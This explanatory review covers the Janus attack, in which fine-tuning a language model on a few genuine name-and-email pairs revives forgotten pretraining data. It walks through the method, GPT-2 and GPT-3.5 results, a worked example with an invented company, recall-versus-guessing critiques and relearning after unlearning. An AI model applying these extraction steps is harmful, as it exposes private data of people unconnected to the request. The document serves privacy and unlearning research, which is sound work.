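# The Janus attack on language models: recovering forgotten personal data by fine-tuning

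## How the Janus attack works

The Janus attack extracts personal data from a large language model by training it a little further. Personal data here means information that identifies someone, such as an email address or a social security number. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a few genuine records, such as ten people's names and email addresses, then asks it for the addresses of other people whose records were in its original training data.

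OpenAI unintentionally made the attack practical on 22 August 2023, when it began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. By October, a team from Indiana University Bloomington and the company JD Cloud had released a preprint, *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten name-and-email pairs from the email archive of the collapsed energy company Enron, and the model then gave correct addresses for 699 of 1,000 other people in the archive. The final version, published at the Association for Computing Machinery's 2024 conference on computer and communications security (CCS), adds tests on a second commercial service and on a dataset of social security numbers. It also omits some of the preprint's material, and the two versions differ in a few important places.

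### Forgotten data and refused requests

A model like GPT-3.5 gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses text gathered mostly from the web. That text includes personal pages, forum profiles and the occasional published mail archive, so the model is trained on some personal data.

Asking a model for personal data from its training text seldom works, for two reasons. Developers use refusal training, often with human feedback, to teach models to decline requests for private information. A model that trains on new material also tends to get worse on older material, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues think personal data is especially likely to be forgotten, because developers usually train on the pretraining text only one to four times and names paired with addresses make up a tiny part of it.

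A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, can help separate the two obstacles. When the team jailbroke GPT-3.5, it readily produced email addresses, but none were correct. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the model had forgotten the real ones. That inference fits poorly with a result that appears in the preprint but not in the final version. An earlier jailbreak, which OpenAI blocked before the team could try it, had scored 29.55% on Enron addresses without any fine-tuning.

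Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset that the user chooses. Companies mostly want it for routine purposes. OpenAI's announcement of its service, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, mentions making a model always reply in German, format its output reliably and match a brand's tone. The customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains the model on them and hosts the result, and the customer sends it prompts. OpenAI keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Janus attacker uses this service as any other customer would.

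### Whose data leaks

Fine-tuning can expose personal data in two quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters may find that the model repeats parts of them to anyone who queries it. The leaked data is the customer's own, and the attacker is a later user. Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on a commercial service in *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* They fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort Enron emails into folders, sent it 1,800 prompts that were either random web text or blank, and recovered 256 distinct items from the training emails, a generous count because it includes company names and dollar amounts. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines the same leak in tasks such as planning medical follow-up,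 where personal data appears in the records the model reads but not in the answers it learns to give.

In the Janus attack, the attacker is the customer who fine-tunes the model. The attacker already owns the uploaded records and gains nothing by recovering them. The attack instead leaks the provider's pretraining data, which concerns people who have no connection with the fine-tuning job. OpenAI's announcement promises that customers own the data they upload and that nobody will train other models on it. This is a sensible protection for uploaded data, but it does not stop pretraining data from leaking.

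Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, classify earlier attacks by the source of the leaked data and place Janus among those that leak pretraining data. They also explain that a researcher who fine-tunes a model on a public corpus cannot easily tell whether a leaked record came from fine-tuning or pretraining, because the same records may have been in the pretraining data. Sun and colleagues tried to address this in their folder-sorting experiment by discarding every item that the original GPT-3 also produced. If Chen and colleagues are right, that precaution is too weak, because fine-tuning may have recovered Enron records that the original model had learned but no longer produced.

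### What the attacker needs

A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do. The Janus attacker must be allowed to fine-tune the model and send prompts to the result, and must have a few genuine association pairs. Each pair links an identifier, such as a name, to personal data, such as that person's email address, and must come from the model's pretraining text. Chen and colleagues suggest taking the pairs from a public dataset that probably went into pretraining, or from an earlier jailbreak, and say that as few as ten can be enough. The preprint also assumed that the attacker could set the learning rate and measure the probability the model assigned to its own output. The final version drops both assumptions.

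The team tried something similar on living people in autumn 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a short list of verified email addresses of New York Times employees, and it returned addresses for more than 30 staff members. One of them, a reporter, found out when Rui Zhu, who co-wrote the Janus paper, emailed the address the model had returned. The Oman Observer reprinted the reporter's account as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024).

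In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the need for genuine pairs impractical and present an attack that doesn't require them. The attacker has the model generate candidate pairs, keeps those to which the model gives the highest probability, and trains the model on them. This raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points on six fairly small models, but the attacker must be able to read the probability the model gives each token (a word or a fragment of one). "Impractical" seems too strong for a case like the newspaper's, since anyone who has corresponded with a few employees already has genuine pairs, though they can't be sure those pairs were in the pretraining text.

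Chen and colleagues compare Janus with two older methods that don't change the model's weights. In one of these, the prefix attack, the attacker supplies the words that came just before the personal data in the training text and looks at how the model continues. This tests what *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) calls verbatim memorization. The paper distinguishes this from associative memorization, in which a person's name or some other fact about them is enough to make the model produce the data. Janus depends on associative memorization, so the attacker need never have seen the original documents.

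The other method, in-context learning, puts a few worked examples into the prompt before the real question. It is closely comparable to fine-tuning because both can use the same pairs in the same wording, and the only difference is whether the weights change. However, GPT-2, which the team used for most of its comparisons, accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which limits how many examples fit in a prompt. The team stopped at 20 examples.

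### Training on other people's records

Suppose the attacker wants one woman's address. The surest way to make the model produce it would be to fine-tune the model on it, but an attacker who could do that would already have the address and wouldn't need the attack. Chen and colleagues call this a catch-22 in the preprint.

Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on the training examples, and then shifts the weights to reduce that error. The attacker therefore does not need the woman's record itself. Any data that moves the weights in roughly the direction her record would is enough, and the natural candidate is other people's names and addresses from the same source.

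The paper offers this as an intuition. Li and colleagues turn it into an inequality. Write *t* for the gradient of the loss on the sought records and *s* for the gradient of the loss on the attacker's own data, where loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers. Let η be the size of the training step and β a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. After one step on the attacker's data,

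new target loss ≤ old target loss − η(*t* · *s*) + ½βη²‖*s*‖²

The product *t* · *s* is large when the two gradients point the same way. If it exceeds ½βη‖*s*‖², the step is certain to lower the loss on people whose records the attacker has never seen. The result covers a single step, and a lower loss does not guarantee that the model will output the right address first. It also does not explain why the gradients would align. The model might still hold traces of both sets of records, or all addresses at one company might follow the same pattern.

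Research on ordinary training gives the idea some support. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a model would output at successive points in training. The model began to output some addresses only long after training on them. Others disappeared, then reappeared after the model trained on text that shared tokens with them.

### The association task and the three stages

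Chen and colleagues treat "give this person's email address" as a task that the model picked up in pretraining along with thousands of others. They write it as

g(T) → C

where T is an identifier and C is the personal data that belongs to it. All the pairs of the relevant kind in the pretraining text form a set S, which splits into two parts, S = S₁ ∪ S₂. The attacker holds the pairs in S₁ and wants the ones in S₂, normally a far larger set. The bet is that training on S₁ revives g as a whole, so that it works on S₂ as well.

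**Building the dataset.** The attacker turns each pair in S₁ into a sentence using the template "The [type] of [identifier] is [item]". Chen and colleagues keep the template simple because some models perform poorly with more complex ones. If a person has several addresses, or several people share one, the attacker puts them all in one sentence. Separate sentences would start the same way but end differently, which the team expects would encourage made-up answers. If the attacker knows something else about the person, such as their employer, the sentence can begin with that.

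**Fine-tuning.** The attacker sets some of the sentences aside as a validation set and trains on the rest, using the ordinary pretraining exercise of predicting the next token. With so few examples a model soon memorises them and gets worse at everyone else, so training has to stop early, typically after two or three passes. The signal for stopping is perplexity:

Perplexity(X) = exp( −(1/|X|) Σ log p(x) )

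Here X is a set of examples, |X| is its size, p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to example x, and the sum runs over all of X. A model that assigned every example a probability of 1 would score 1, and one that assigned each a probability of 1/8 would score 8.

The paper is inconsistent about which examples determine when to stop training. It describes monitoring the validation set, but then defines perplexity over the training set and ends training once the perplexity "of the training data" rises above a threshold δ. That last step is almost certainly wrong, since perplexity on the training data normally falls during training. The introduction mentions evaluation data and avoiding overfitting, which suggests that training should stop when the model starts to assign lower probability to the held-out pairs.

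It is unclear how much the rule contributes. For GPT-3.5, the team used OpenAI's default fine-tuning interface. The preprint also describes a simpler, earlier version of the attack that used ten question-and-answer pairs and none of the refinements. It recovered an average of 557 out of 1,000 addresses over five runs, and 650 in the best run.

To query the fine-tuned model, the attacker repeats the template with a new name and leaves the end blank. For chat models such as GPT-3.5, the training examples and the query use a question-and-answer format instead. In the GPT-2 experiments, the team had the model generate 256 tokens and counted only the first address in the output. The recovery rate is the share of targeted people, excluding those in the attacker's own pairs, for whom that first address is correct.

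Suppose a freight company called Halden fails, a court publishes its staff's emails, and the archive ends up in a model's pretraining text. A former supplier has the addresses of eight Halden employees and wants a ninth, that of Priya Lindqvist. One of the eight, Ines Falk, used two addresses, so the supplier puts both in a single sentence: "The email address of Ines Falk is ifalk@halden.example and kestrel@falk.example." The supplier trains on six sentences and holds back two, with δ set at 9. After the first pass, the model gives the two held-back sentences probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 (unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple), for a perplexity of 8. After the second pass, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8 and the perplexity is 4. After the third, the probabilities fall to 1/5 and 1/20, the perplexity rises to 10, which is above δ, and training stops.

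The supplier now enters "The email address of Priya Lindqvist is" and the model continues with northpier7@halden.example. If that address is correct, it must have come from the archive, because nobody could work it out from her name. If the answer had been plindqvist@halden.example, the model could have guessed it from the pattern in Ines Falk's sentence alone.

### Recovery without a list of names

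So far the attacker has known whose data to look for, which Chen and colleagues call targeted recovery. In non-targeted recovery, the attacker has no names and tries to extract as much personal data as possible about anyone. The training is the same, but the attacker then fills the identifier slot with a random string of letters, and the model often outputs a real person's data. The researchers attribute this to overgeneralisation, meaning that the examples train the model to follow anything in that slot with an item of personal data, and different strings produce different items.

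The preprint describes training the model in reverse, from the data to the identifier. The final version describes the usual direction, from the identifier to the data, but its example still runs in reverse. It uses training sentences such as "the person name in the United States is John Smith" and queries that replace the country with gibberish.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the largest GPT-2 model with 30 training examples from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Over 10,000 queries, 21.13% of the names the model produced were in the private dataset, compared with 5.00% when the team used an empty prompt. The attack recovered 2.35% of the names in the dataset, compared with 0.19% for the empty prompt. Roughly four in five of the names it produced were wrong, and a real attacker could not have told which. The names were also surrounded by gibberish, which makes this form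 of the attack much less useful against any particular person.

### The GPT-2 test bed

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-3.5's weights, and the team had to rely on earlier research for the claim that its training text included the Enron emails. To study forgotten data properly, they needed a model that was known to have learned the data and then shown to have forgotten it. They made one from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with public weights.

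The researchers first trained GPT-2 on a private dataset until its perplexity on a held-out half stopped falling. They then trained it on WikiText, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from well-rated Wikipedia articles, until it seemed to have forgotten the private data. Just before the attack, direct questions elicited the correct address for between 0.04% and 0.11% of the 10,097 Enron pairs, depending on the size of the model, which ranged from 124 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. Because the researchers had access to the weights at every stage, they could also compare the model's internal representations before and after the forgetting.

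The private datasets were the Enron emails, about 11,500 human rights judgments that link people to places, and Ai4Privacy, which links usernames to social security numbers. For Enron and the judgments, software picked out the names and other items. The team paired a name with an address if both appeared in the same text, and chose the nearest address when there were several. An answer counted as correct if it matched this pairing, which may sometimes have joined a name to somebody else's address.

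Li and colleagues apply the same design to six open models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 Enron pairs and then WikiText. They are more careful about the word "forgotten" and call the associations "hidden", meaning only that the model seldom produces them on request. They leave open whether any trace of the associations remains in the model.

Chen and colleagues concede that the simulation may have affected their results. Pretraining mixes all the data together, whereas the test bed trains the model on the private data in one block and then on a block of Wikipedia. GPT-2's original training data may also have included some of the private data. A model probably retains emails more strongly when it trains on them in one block than when they are scattered through a large part of the web, so the recovery rates on GPT-2 are a poor guide to how much could be recovered from a commercial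 model.

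## Whether the data was recalled or guessed

A fine-tuned model may recall a person's address because its weights retain information from training on that person's record. It may also guess, combining the person's name with an address format it learned from the attacker's examples. Only recall leaks training data, but the recovery rate counts both.

The table below gives the main results from Chen and colleagues. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, it compares the attack with asking the model directly before the attack. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, it compares the attack with the better of two jailbreak prompts, one of which included five worked examples. LLaMA-2 here is an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned through Microsoft's Azure AI Studio. The WikiText questions are about where people mentioned in Wikipedia articles live.

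| Model | Data sought | Pairs used | Without fine-tuning | After Janus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Enron emails, all addresses | 30 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| GPT-2 XL | Enron emails, non-Enron addresses | 30 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Court-case locations | 30 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| GPT-2 XL | Social security numbers | 30 | 0.06% | 2.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | Enron addresses | 10 | 0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Enron addresses | 100 | 0% | 65.8% |
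| GPT-3.5 | WikiText locations | 10 | 0.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | WikiText locations | 100 | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| LLaMA-2 | Enron addresses | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 | WikiText locations | 100 | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues claim that Janus increases the number of recovered items by more than 10 times. In targeted recovery, this is true for ten of the twelve combinations of GPT-2 model and dataset. The exceptions are non-Enron addresses on GPT-2 Large, which rose from 0.31% to 2.30%, and social security numbers on the smallest GPT-2, which rose from 0.12% to 0.76%. The multiples are not very informative because the starting figures are so low. On GPT-2 XL, recovery of the 1,618 social security numbers rose from 0.06% to 2.08%, or from one number to about 34.

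In non-targeted recovery, where the attacker has no names to ask about, the share of the dataset's names that the model produced rose at least twelvefold in every test. Precision, the share of the model's answers that were in the dataset, rose about fourfold at most. For Enron on GPT-2 XL, it rose only from 15.52% to 16.48%, so an attacker would have gotten more real names but had little more reason to trust any one answer.

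### The Enron address pattern

Most Enron staff had addresses of the form first.last@enron.com. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022), Huang, Shao and Chang tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training text includes the Enron emails. They excluded every enron.com address because a model can easily follow the pattern, which "makes the analysis meaningless".

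Guessing worked well even on the 3,238 addresses the researchers kept. They wrote a simple program that looks at five example addresses from the target's domain, finds which of 28 formats (such as initial plus surname) is most common among them, and applies it to the target's name. The program got 46.85% of the addresses right. The largest GPT-Neo model, with five examples from the same domain in its prompt, got 37.06% right, and all but 17 of its 1,200 correct answers matched one of the 28 formats. When the examples came from random domains, the model also had to work out the target's domain, and it got 0.59% right.

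Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Enron's address pattern may inflate their results, so they report non-Enron addresses separately. If the 3,283 non-Enron targets are a subset of the full 10,097, the attack on GPT-2 XL made about 3,550 correct predictions, of which only about 122 were non-Enron addresses and the other 97% ended in enron.com. This split is approximate because the success rates for all targets and for non-Enron targets may come from separate fine-tuning runs.

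The team gives no such breakdown for GPT-3.5, and doesn't compare its 699 correct answers with those of a simple rule. If the 1,000 targets had the same mix as the GPT-2 set, about 675 would have had enron.com addresses, so guessing the Enron format perfectly would not quite account for all 699. But the mix is unknown, and if nearly all the targets were Enron staff, guessing could account for every correct answer.

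Two other results on GPT-2 suggest that the model was copying a format. A single training pair recovered 15.47% of the Enron addresses, and ten pairs recovered 30.61%. One example contains little information about thousands of other people, but it can show what a company's addresses look like. It might also be enough to revive the whole task, as Chen and colleagues believe. The team also trained on 50 pairs and varied how many of them were yahoo.com addresses. When all 50 were, nearly 90% of the model's answers were too, even though most addresses in the dataset end in enron.com. A model that was recalling each person's address would not have changed the domain to match the examples.

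### Results that guessing does not explain

The social security numbers are the best evidence of recall in the Janus paper. Nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username. Unless a few numbers recur across many users, the correct answers, only 34 out of 1,618, must come from the training data.

The non-Enron addresses also suggest recall, though less clearly. GPT-2 XL produced about 6 of them before the attack and about 122 after it. To guess one, a model has to get both the name format and the domain right, and GPT-Neo seldom did this without a hint about the domain. But Chen and colleagues don't state which domains appeared in the 30 training pairs. If many of the targets shared those domains, guessing would have been easier.

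The locations are much weaker evidence of recall. A model that gave everyone the same common country would be right as often as that country appeared in the data, and fewer than fifty countries are under the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. A model could also guess a person's nationality from their name. The team doesn't report how either kind of guess would have scored on the court cases or on WikiText.

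Janus also did better than in-context learning. On GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning on 20 pairs recovered 31.67% of all Enron addresses, while the best prompt with worked examples recovered 18.11%. For non-Enron addresses the figures were 2.13% and 0.40%, and for social security numbers 1.45% and 0.31%. Before the Wikipedia training, the two methods had performed about equally well. If the examples only showed the model a format, it is not obvious why forgetting should have hurt in-context learning so much more than Janus.

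Training on a large amount of encyclopedia text may simply have made the model worse at following examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues found something like this when they repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Medium. After Wikipedia training, the model gave 42% of the target addresses in response to a direct question, but only 6.7% when the prompt also contained five genuine pairs. In-context learning therefore seems a poor measure of how well these small models can guess.

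### Two puzzling zeros

After fine-tuning on 100 genuine pairs, LLaMA-2 answered 98.2% of the questions with an email address but got no Enron addresses right. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta probably left the Enron emails out of the training data, since Meta had described removing sites that held a lot of personal information. If so, the attack worked only on the model that had been trained on the emails, which is what we would expect if that model was recalling addresses rather than guessing them.

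But a score of exactly zero is hard to believe. After 100 examples, a model of this size should be able to write addresses in the form first.last@enron.com, which would be correct for many Enron employees. Something may have gone wrong in the fine-tuning or the scoring, or the targets may have been unusual.

The zero for GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak and five examples is just as odd. The team used the same pairs for these prompts as for fine-tuning, yet reports that most of the answers were not Enron addresses. Others have had far more success with examples in a prompt. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on addresses from the Enron emails, and also excluded the enron.com ones as too predictable. According to *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, the two models got about 5% and 4% right without examples, and up to 48.19% with them.

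That high figure probably involves little recall. *BEAVER* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, describes prompts with five examples from the target's own email domain. Under the same conditions, and on a similar set of addresses, the simple program written by Huang and colleagues scored almost as well. The result does show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can pick up an address format from a few examples, so the 0% in the Janus paper is not a fair measure of what GPT-3.5 could have guessed. Both zeros would make sense if Chen and colleagues had chosen people whose addresses can't be worked out from their names. In that case 699 correct answers would be overwhelming evidence of recall, but the Janus paper doesn't mention choosing people this way.

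### Tests on living people

In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tried a similar attack on GPT-4. They fine-tuned it on the addresses of 10 public figures, mostly AI researchers, and on 10 invented names for which the correct response was that it didn't know the person. They then asked for the addresses of 20 other AI researchers and could confirm that 10 of the answers were correct.

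Eight of those 10 addresses were simple combinations of the person's full first name, surname and domain, so the model could have guessed them, although it would still have needed to choose the right domain. The other two were harder to guess and look like recall, but GPT-4 may never have forgotten them. It normally refuses to give out email addresses, and fine-tuning may only have stopped it refusing.

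The New York Times reporter wrote that 80% of the work email addresses GPT-3.5 Turbo returned were correct, while personal ones were often wrong. Guessing would produce the same difference, because a large employer's addresses usually share a format and a personal address could be almost anything. The model could have picked up the employer's format from the verified examples the researchers had given it. A correct personal address would be better evidence of recall, especially if it had little to do with the person's name.

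### People the model had never seen

The most direct way to separate recall from guessing is to run the attack on people who were not in the training data, because any correct answers about them must be guesses. Chen and colleagues could have done this with GPT-2, since they kept half of each private dataset out of training. They report no recovery rates for those people.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* makes this comparison for models that nobody has attacked by fine-tuning. The paper first measures how much of the answer is already in the prompt. For a target *s* and a prompt *p*, the overlap is

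c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target share, and |s| is the length of the target, after changing both texts to lower case and removing punctuation. A score of 0 means they share no characters, and a score of 1 means the prompt contains the whole target. For an email address, the researchers score the part before the @ sign and the domain (without its ending) separately, then average the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

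In the earlier example of the invented freight company, suppose the prompt is "The email address of Priya Lindqvist is". For plindqvist@halden.example, the prompt contains 9 of the 10 characters before the @ sign in an unbroken run, and "al", which is 2 of the 6 letters of "halden". The score is 11/16, or about 0.69. For northpier7@halden.example, the longest match in each part is only 2 characters, so the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

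The researchers tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The largest model was right about 0.06% of the time when given a name and asked for an email address. About 80% of the three models' correct answers were at common public domains, particularly Gmail, and the addresses overlapped heavily with the names. When the researchers repeated the test on 16,826 records that were not in the training data, the success rate rose with the overlap score in almost exactly the same way as it had for records in the training data. For these models, a correct address therefore did not indicate that the person had been in the training data.

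This is a good reason to distrust recovery rates that ignore overlap, but it doesn't refute Janus. The attack is meant for data that a model won't produce when asked directly, so a low success rate before fine-tuning is consistent with it. The difference between the two groups is also sometimes larger. When Huang and colleagues used a prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, GPT-Neo got 1.24% of addresses right if they were in its training data and 0.19% if they were not.

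The overlap score would also need adjustment before anyone could use it on Janus. It compares the answer with the prompt, but a fine-tuned model has also learned a domain and a format from the attacker's pairs, so an answer could score low and still be a guess.

### Controls in *Sleeping Secrets*

Li and colleagues ran the comparison on fine-tuned models. They tested their own attack, which uses self-generated pairs, and a version closer to Janus, which uses 50 genuine pairs. The targets were 100 of the 3,000 Enron addresses they had taught each model before training it on Wikipedia. They counted an answer as correct if the address appeared anywhere in the next 48 tokens.

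In the main test, the researchers built each name from the email address, so an address beginning alice.smith would give the name "Alice Smith". This makes guessing the address unusually easy, and they ran several further tests to see how much that mattered. The table shows the percentage of addresses recovered. Apart from the first two rows, the tests use separately trained models, so it is safest to compare figures only within a row.

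| Test | Before the attack | Self-generated pairs | Genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63 | 66.3 |
| Same, but targets never in training | 13 | 13 | not reported |
| Invented names with random addresses | 1 | 2 | not reported |
| Names taken from message headers | 27 | 77.7 | 98.0 |
| Same, non-Enron addresses only | 46 | 46.7 | 80.7 |

For the second row, Li and colleagues took the weight changes from the first attack and applied them to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 targets. Recovery stayed at 13%, whereas the same changes had added 21 percentage points on the original model. This is strong evidence that the attack depends on what the model saw earlier, but it isn't conclusive, because they computed the changes for the original model and those changes may have suited the second model less well. Running the full attack on the second model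 would have been a fairer test.

Correct answers among the generated pairs could also have helped the attack. To rule this out, the team generated pairs for invented people and checked that none of the target addresses appeared among them. Recovery on GPT-2 Medium still rose, from 42% to 57.3%. The model therefore wasn't copying the answers from its new training data, though it could have been relying on general patterns in how addresses are written.

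The random addresses are the hardest case for the attack because each invented person's address began with 12 random characters, which can't be guessed from the name. The model could produce 95% of these addresses before the Wikipedia training and 1% afterwards. Three rounds of the attack raised this to 2%, and a single round in a later test had no effect. An address unrelated to its owner's name therefore seems fairly safe, at least when the attacker relies on self-generated pairs. Li and colleagues don't report trying genuine pairs here, so the closest test of whether those would work better is still the Janus paper's test on social security numbers.

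For the last two rows, the team took people's names from message headers instead of building them from the addresses. Self-generated pairs worked very well when most of the addresses ended in enron.com but had almost no effect on the non-Enron addresses. In that respect, the result resembles the sharp drop that Chen and colleagues found on GPT-2.

Genuine pairs did much better, raising recovery of the non-Enron addresses from 46% to 80.7%. That is far above the 3.71% in the Janus paper, although this model had forgotten much less to begin with. Guessing seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the addresses came from outside companies and the model had to get the domain right as well as the name. The model probably still guessed some of them, because many of the addresses resemble their owners' names. Testing a matching model that had never trained on these people would show how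 much of the gain came from guessing, but Li and colleagues report no such test with genuine pairs.

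## Why forgotten data can return, and what that means for unlearning

Suppose the model in the freight-company example was trained on Priya Lindqvist's address and now gives a wrong one when asked. Traces of the address may survive in the weights without appearing in the output, or later training may have overwritten them all, and we can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

An item from the training data is available if the model outputs it on request, hidden if the model fails to output it but traces of it remain, and erased if no trace remains. After catastrophic forgetting, the item is no longer available, but it may be hidden rather than erased.

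Nobody can look up an address in a model's weights, so researchers define erasure by comparison. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual standard, which is that the model should behave like one trained from scratch without the item. The retrained model might still guess an address from its owner's name, so a correct answer doesn't always mean erasure has failed.

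### Comparing layers before and after forgetting

Recovery rates are one reason to think that Janus recovers hidden data, but the model may have guessed some of the addresses. Chen and colleagues also examined the internals of GPT-2 Small after it learned the Enron pairs, after WikiText training made it forget them, and after the Janus attack.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two models represent the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Let each row of a matrix X be one model's representation of one input at a given layer, let Y hold the other model's representations, and subtract the average from every column. In its common linear form,

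CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ) )

XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. Taking the trace, tr, here means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

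The team compared models on pairs that were not in the attack's training data, using the model that had learned those pairs as the reference. After the WikiText training, similarity to the reference stayed high in most layers, especially the early ones, and fell mainly in the last. After the attack, it rose in every layer and nearly returned to its original level. The attack used only 0.1% of the pairs for training, probably a few dozen at most.

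Chen and colleagues conclude that the forgetting left most of the relevant features intact, so a few examples were enough to restore the rest. Xu and colleagues suggest this may happen because a small change to the final layers can greatly alter a model's output probabilities while leaving the deeper representations almost unchanged.

The team also tested whether more ordinary text would have done more damage to the features. Similarity in the second-to-last layer fell slightly until there was 20% as much WikiText as Enron data, then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the features would survive real pretraining too. This is a large extrapolation, because real pretraining uses many times more other text than any one email archive contains.

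### Real, unseen and random pairs

In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the attack with three kinds of fine-tuning data: real pairs from the model's earlier training, real pairs from the half of the dataset they had held back, and random strings. The pairs from earlier training brought the model's representations closest to those of the model that had learned the data. The unseen pairs and random strings scored about the same in layers 1 to 8, but the random strings did much worse in layers 9 to 11.

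The paper presents this as evidence that real pairs make the attack work best, but it gives only CKA scores and no recovery rates for the other two kinds of data. Those rates would matter to an attacker who has genuine addresses but doesn't know whether the model ever saw them. Li and colleagues raised recovery with pairs about invented people, so real pairs may help without being necessary.

### What similar representations leave open

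CKA can stay high even when a model loses the details that matter. For example, suppose a layer represents each person with a single number, with 11 and 9 for two Enron employees and −9 and −11 for two outsiders. After more training, the numbers are 10, 10, −10 and −10. The two employees now have the same number, yet the layer's CKA with its earlier version is 400² / (404 × 400), or about 0.99. The layer still separates employees from outsiders, which might help a model choose a domain but not a particular person's address.

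The GPT-2 results have the same weakness. CKA similarity stayed high in most layers even though the model now answered almost no direct questions correctly. The addresses may have been hidden, or CKA may have been measuring mostly general features of names and email addresses.

Chen and colleagues report no comparison with the original GPT-2, before any Enron training, which would have helped to settle this. If that model's early layers also closely matched those of the model that had learned the pairs, the match after WikiText training would be no evidence that Enron data had survived. They also describe the inputs as pairs, which suggests that the inputs may have included the addresses themselves. In that case the model would have been representing an address in its input, with no need to recall it from training.

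All of this evidence comes from one small model with a simulated history of learning and forgetting. The CKA analysis makes it plausible that the model kept a general ability to link names with addresses. The recovered social security numbers are much better evidence that particular people's data survived.

### From forgetting to unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Chen and colleagues did not test any unlearning method, but their work is relevant because data that a model no longer outputs may still be in the model, whether it was forgotten or deliberately unlearned.

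Researchers check for this with relearning attacks, in which they briefly fine-tune an unlearned model to see whether the material comes back. Many early attacks fine-tuned the model on the unlearned material itself, so it might have been learning the material again. Hu, Fu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) by training on one part of the material and testing on the rest, much as Janus does with its pairs.

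One of their tests used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They unlearned 200 answers about ten authors from a small model called Phi-1.5, using gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the chosen text less probable. They then fine-tuned it on some of the same material, leaving out everything that mentioned the book titles they hoped to recover. When asked to continue a list of one author's books, the original model gave "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the fine-tuned model again gave "Le Petit Sultan", a title nobody could guess from the author's name.

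In a similar test, a model recovered the name Hermione Granger after training on Harry Potter text from which the researchers had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Success in both tests exceeded 70% when the unlearning had been light, and fell as the unlearning went further. More fine-tuning didn't always improve recovery. On TOFU, success dropped after about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment to test when this works. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had originally appeared seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. The rate reached only 23% when the pair had appeared three times,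 and stayed at zero when it had appeared once.

This suggests that a rare association is harder to revive, so a person whose address was published once may be at less risk. But the experiment was small, and it tested deliberate unlearning rather than the forgetting that happens when a model trains on other text.

### Which data brings the material back

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of fine-tuning data matters. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn paper abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on that material fell from 78.90% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on the unlearned material, on similar material it was supposed to keep, or on unrelated text. The table shows its accuracy on the unlearned material afterwards.

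| Amount of fine-tuning data, relative to the unlearned material | Unlearned material | Kept material | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

With small amounts of data, indirect material was almost useless. This is consistent with Janus, where other people's addresses were enough, because those addresses came from the same forgotten dataset as the targets. The first column is therefore the closest match to Janus. At the 10% level, the model had not been retrained on most of the material it then got right.

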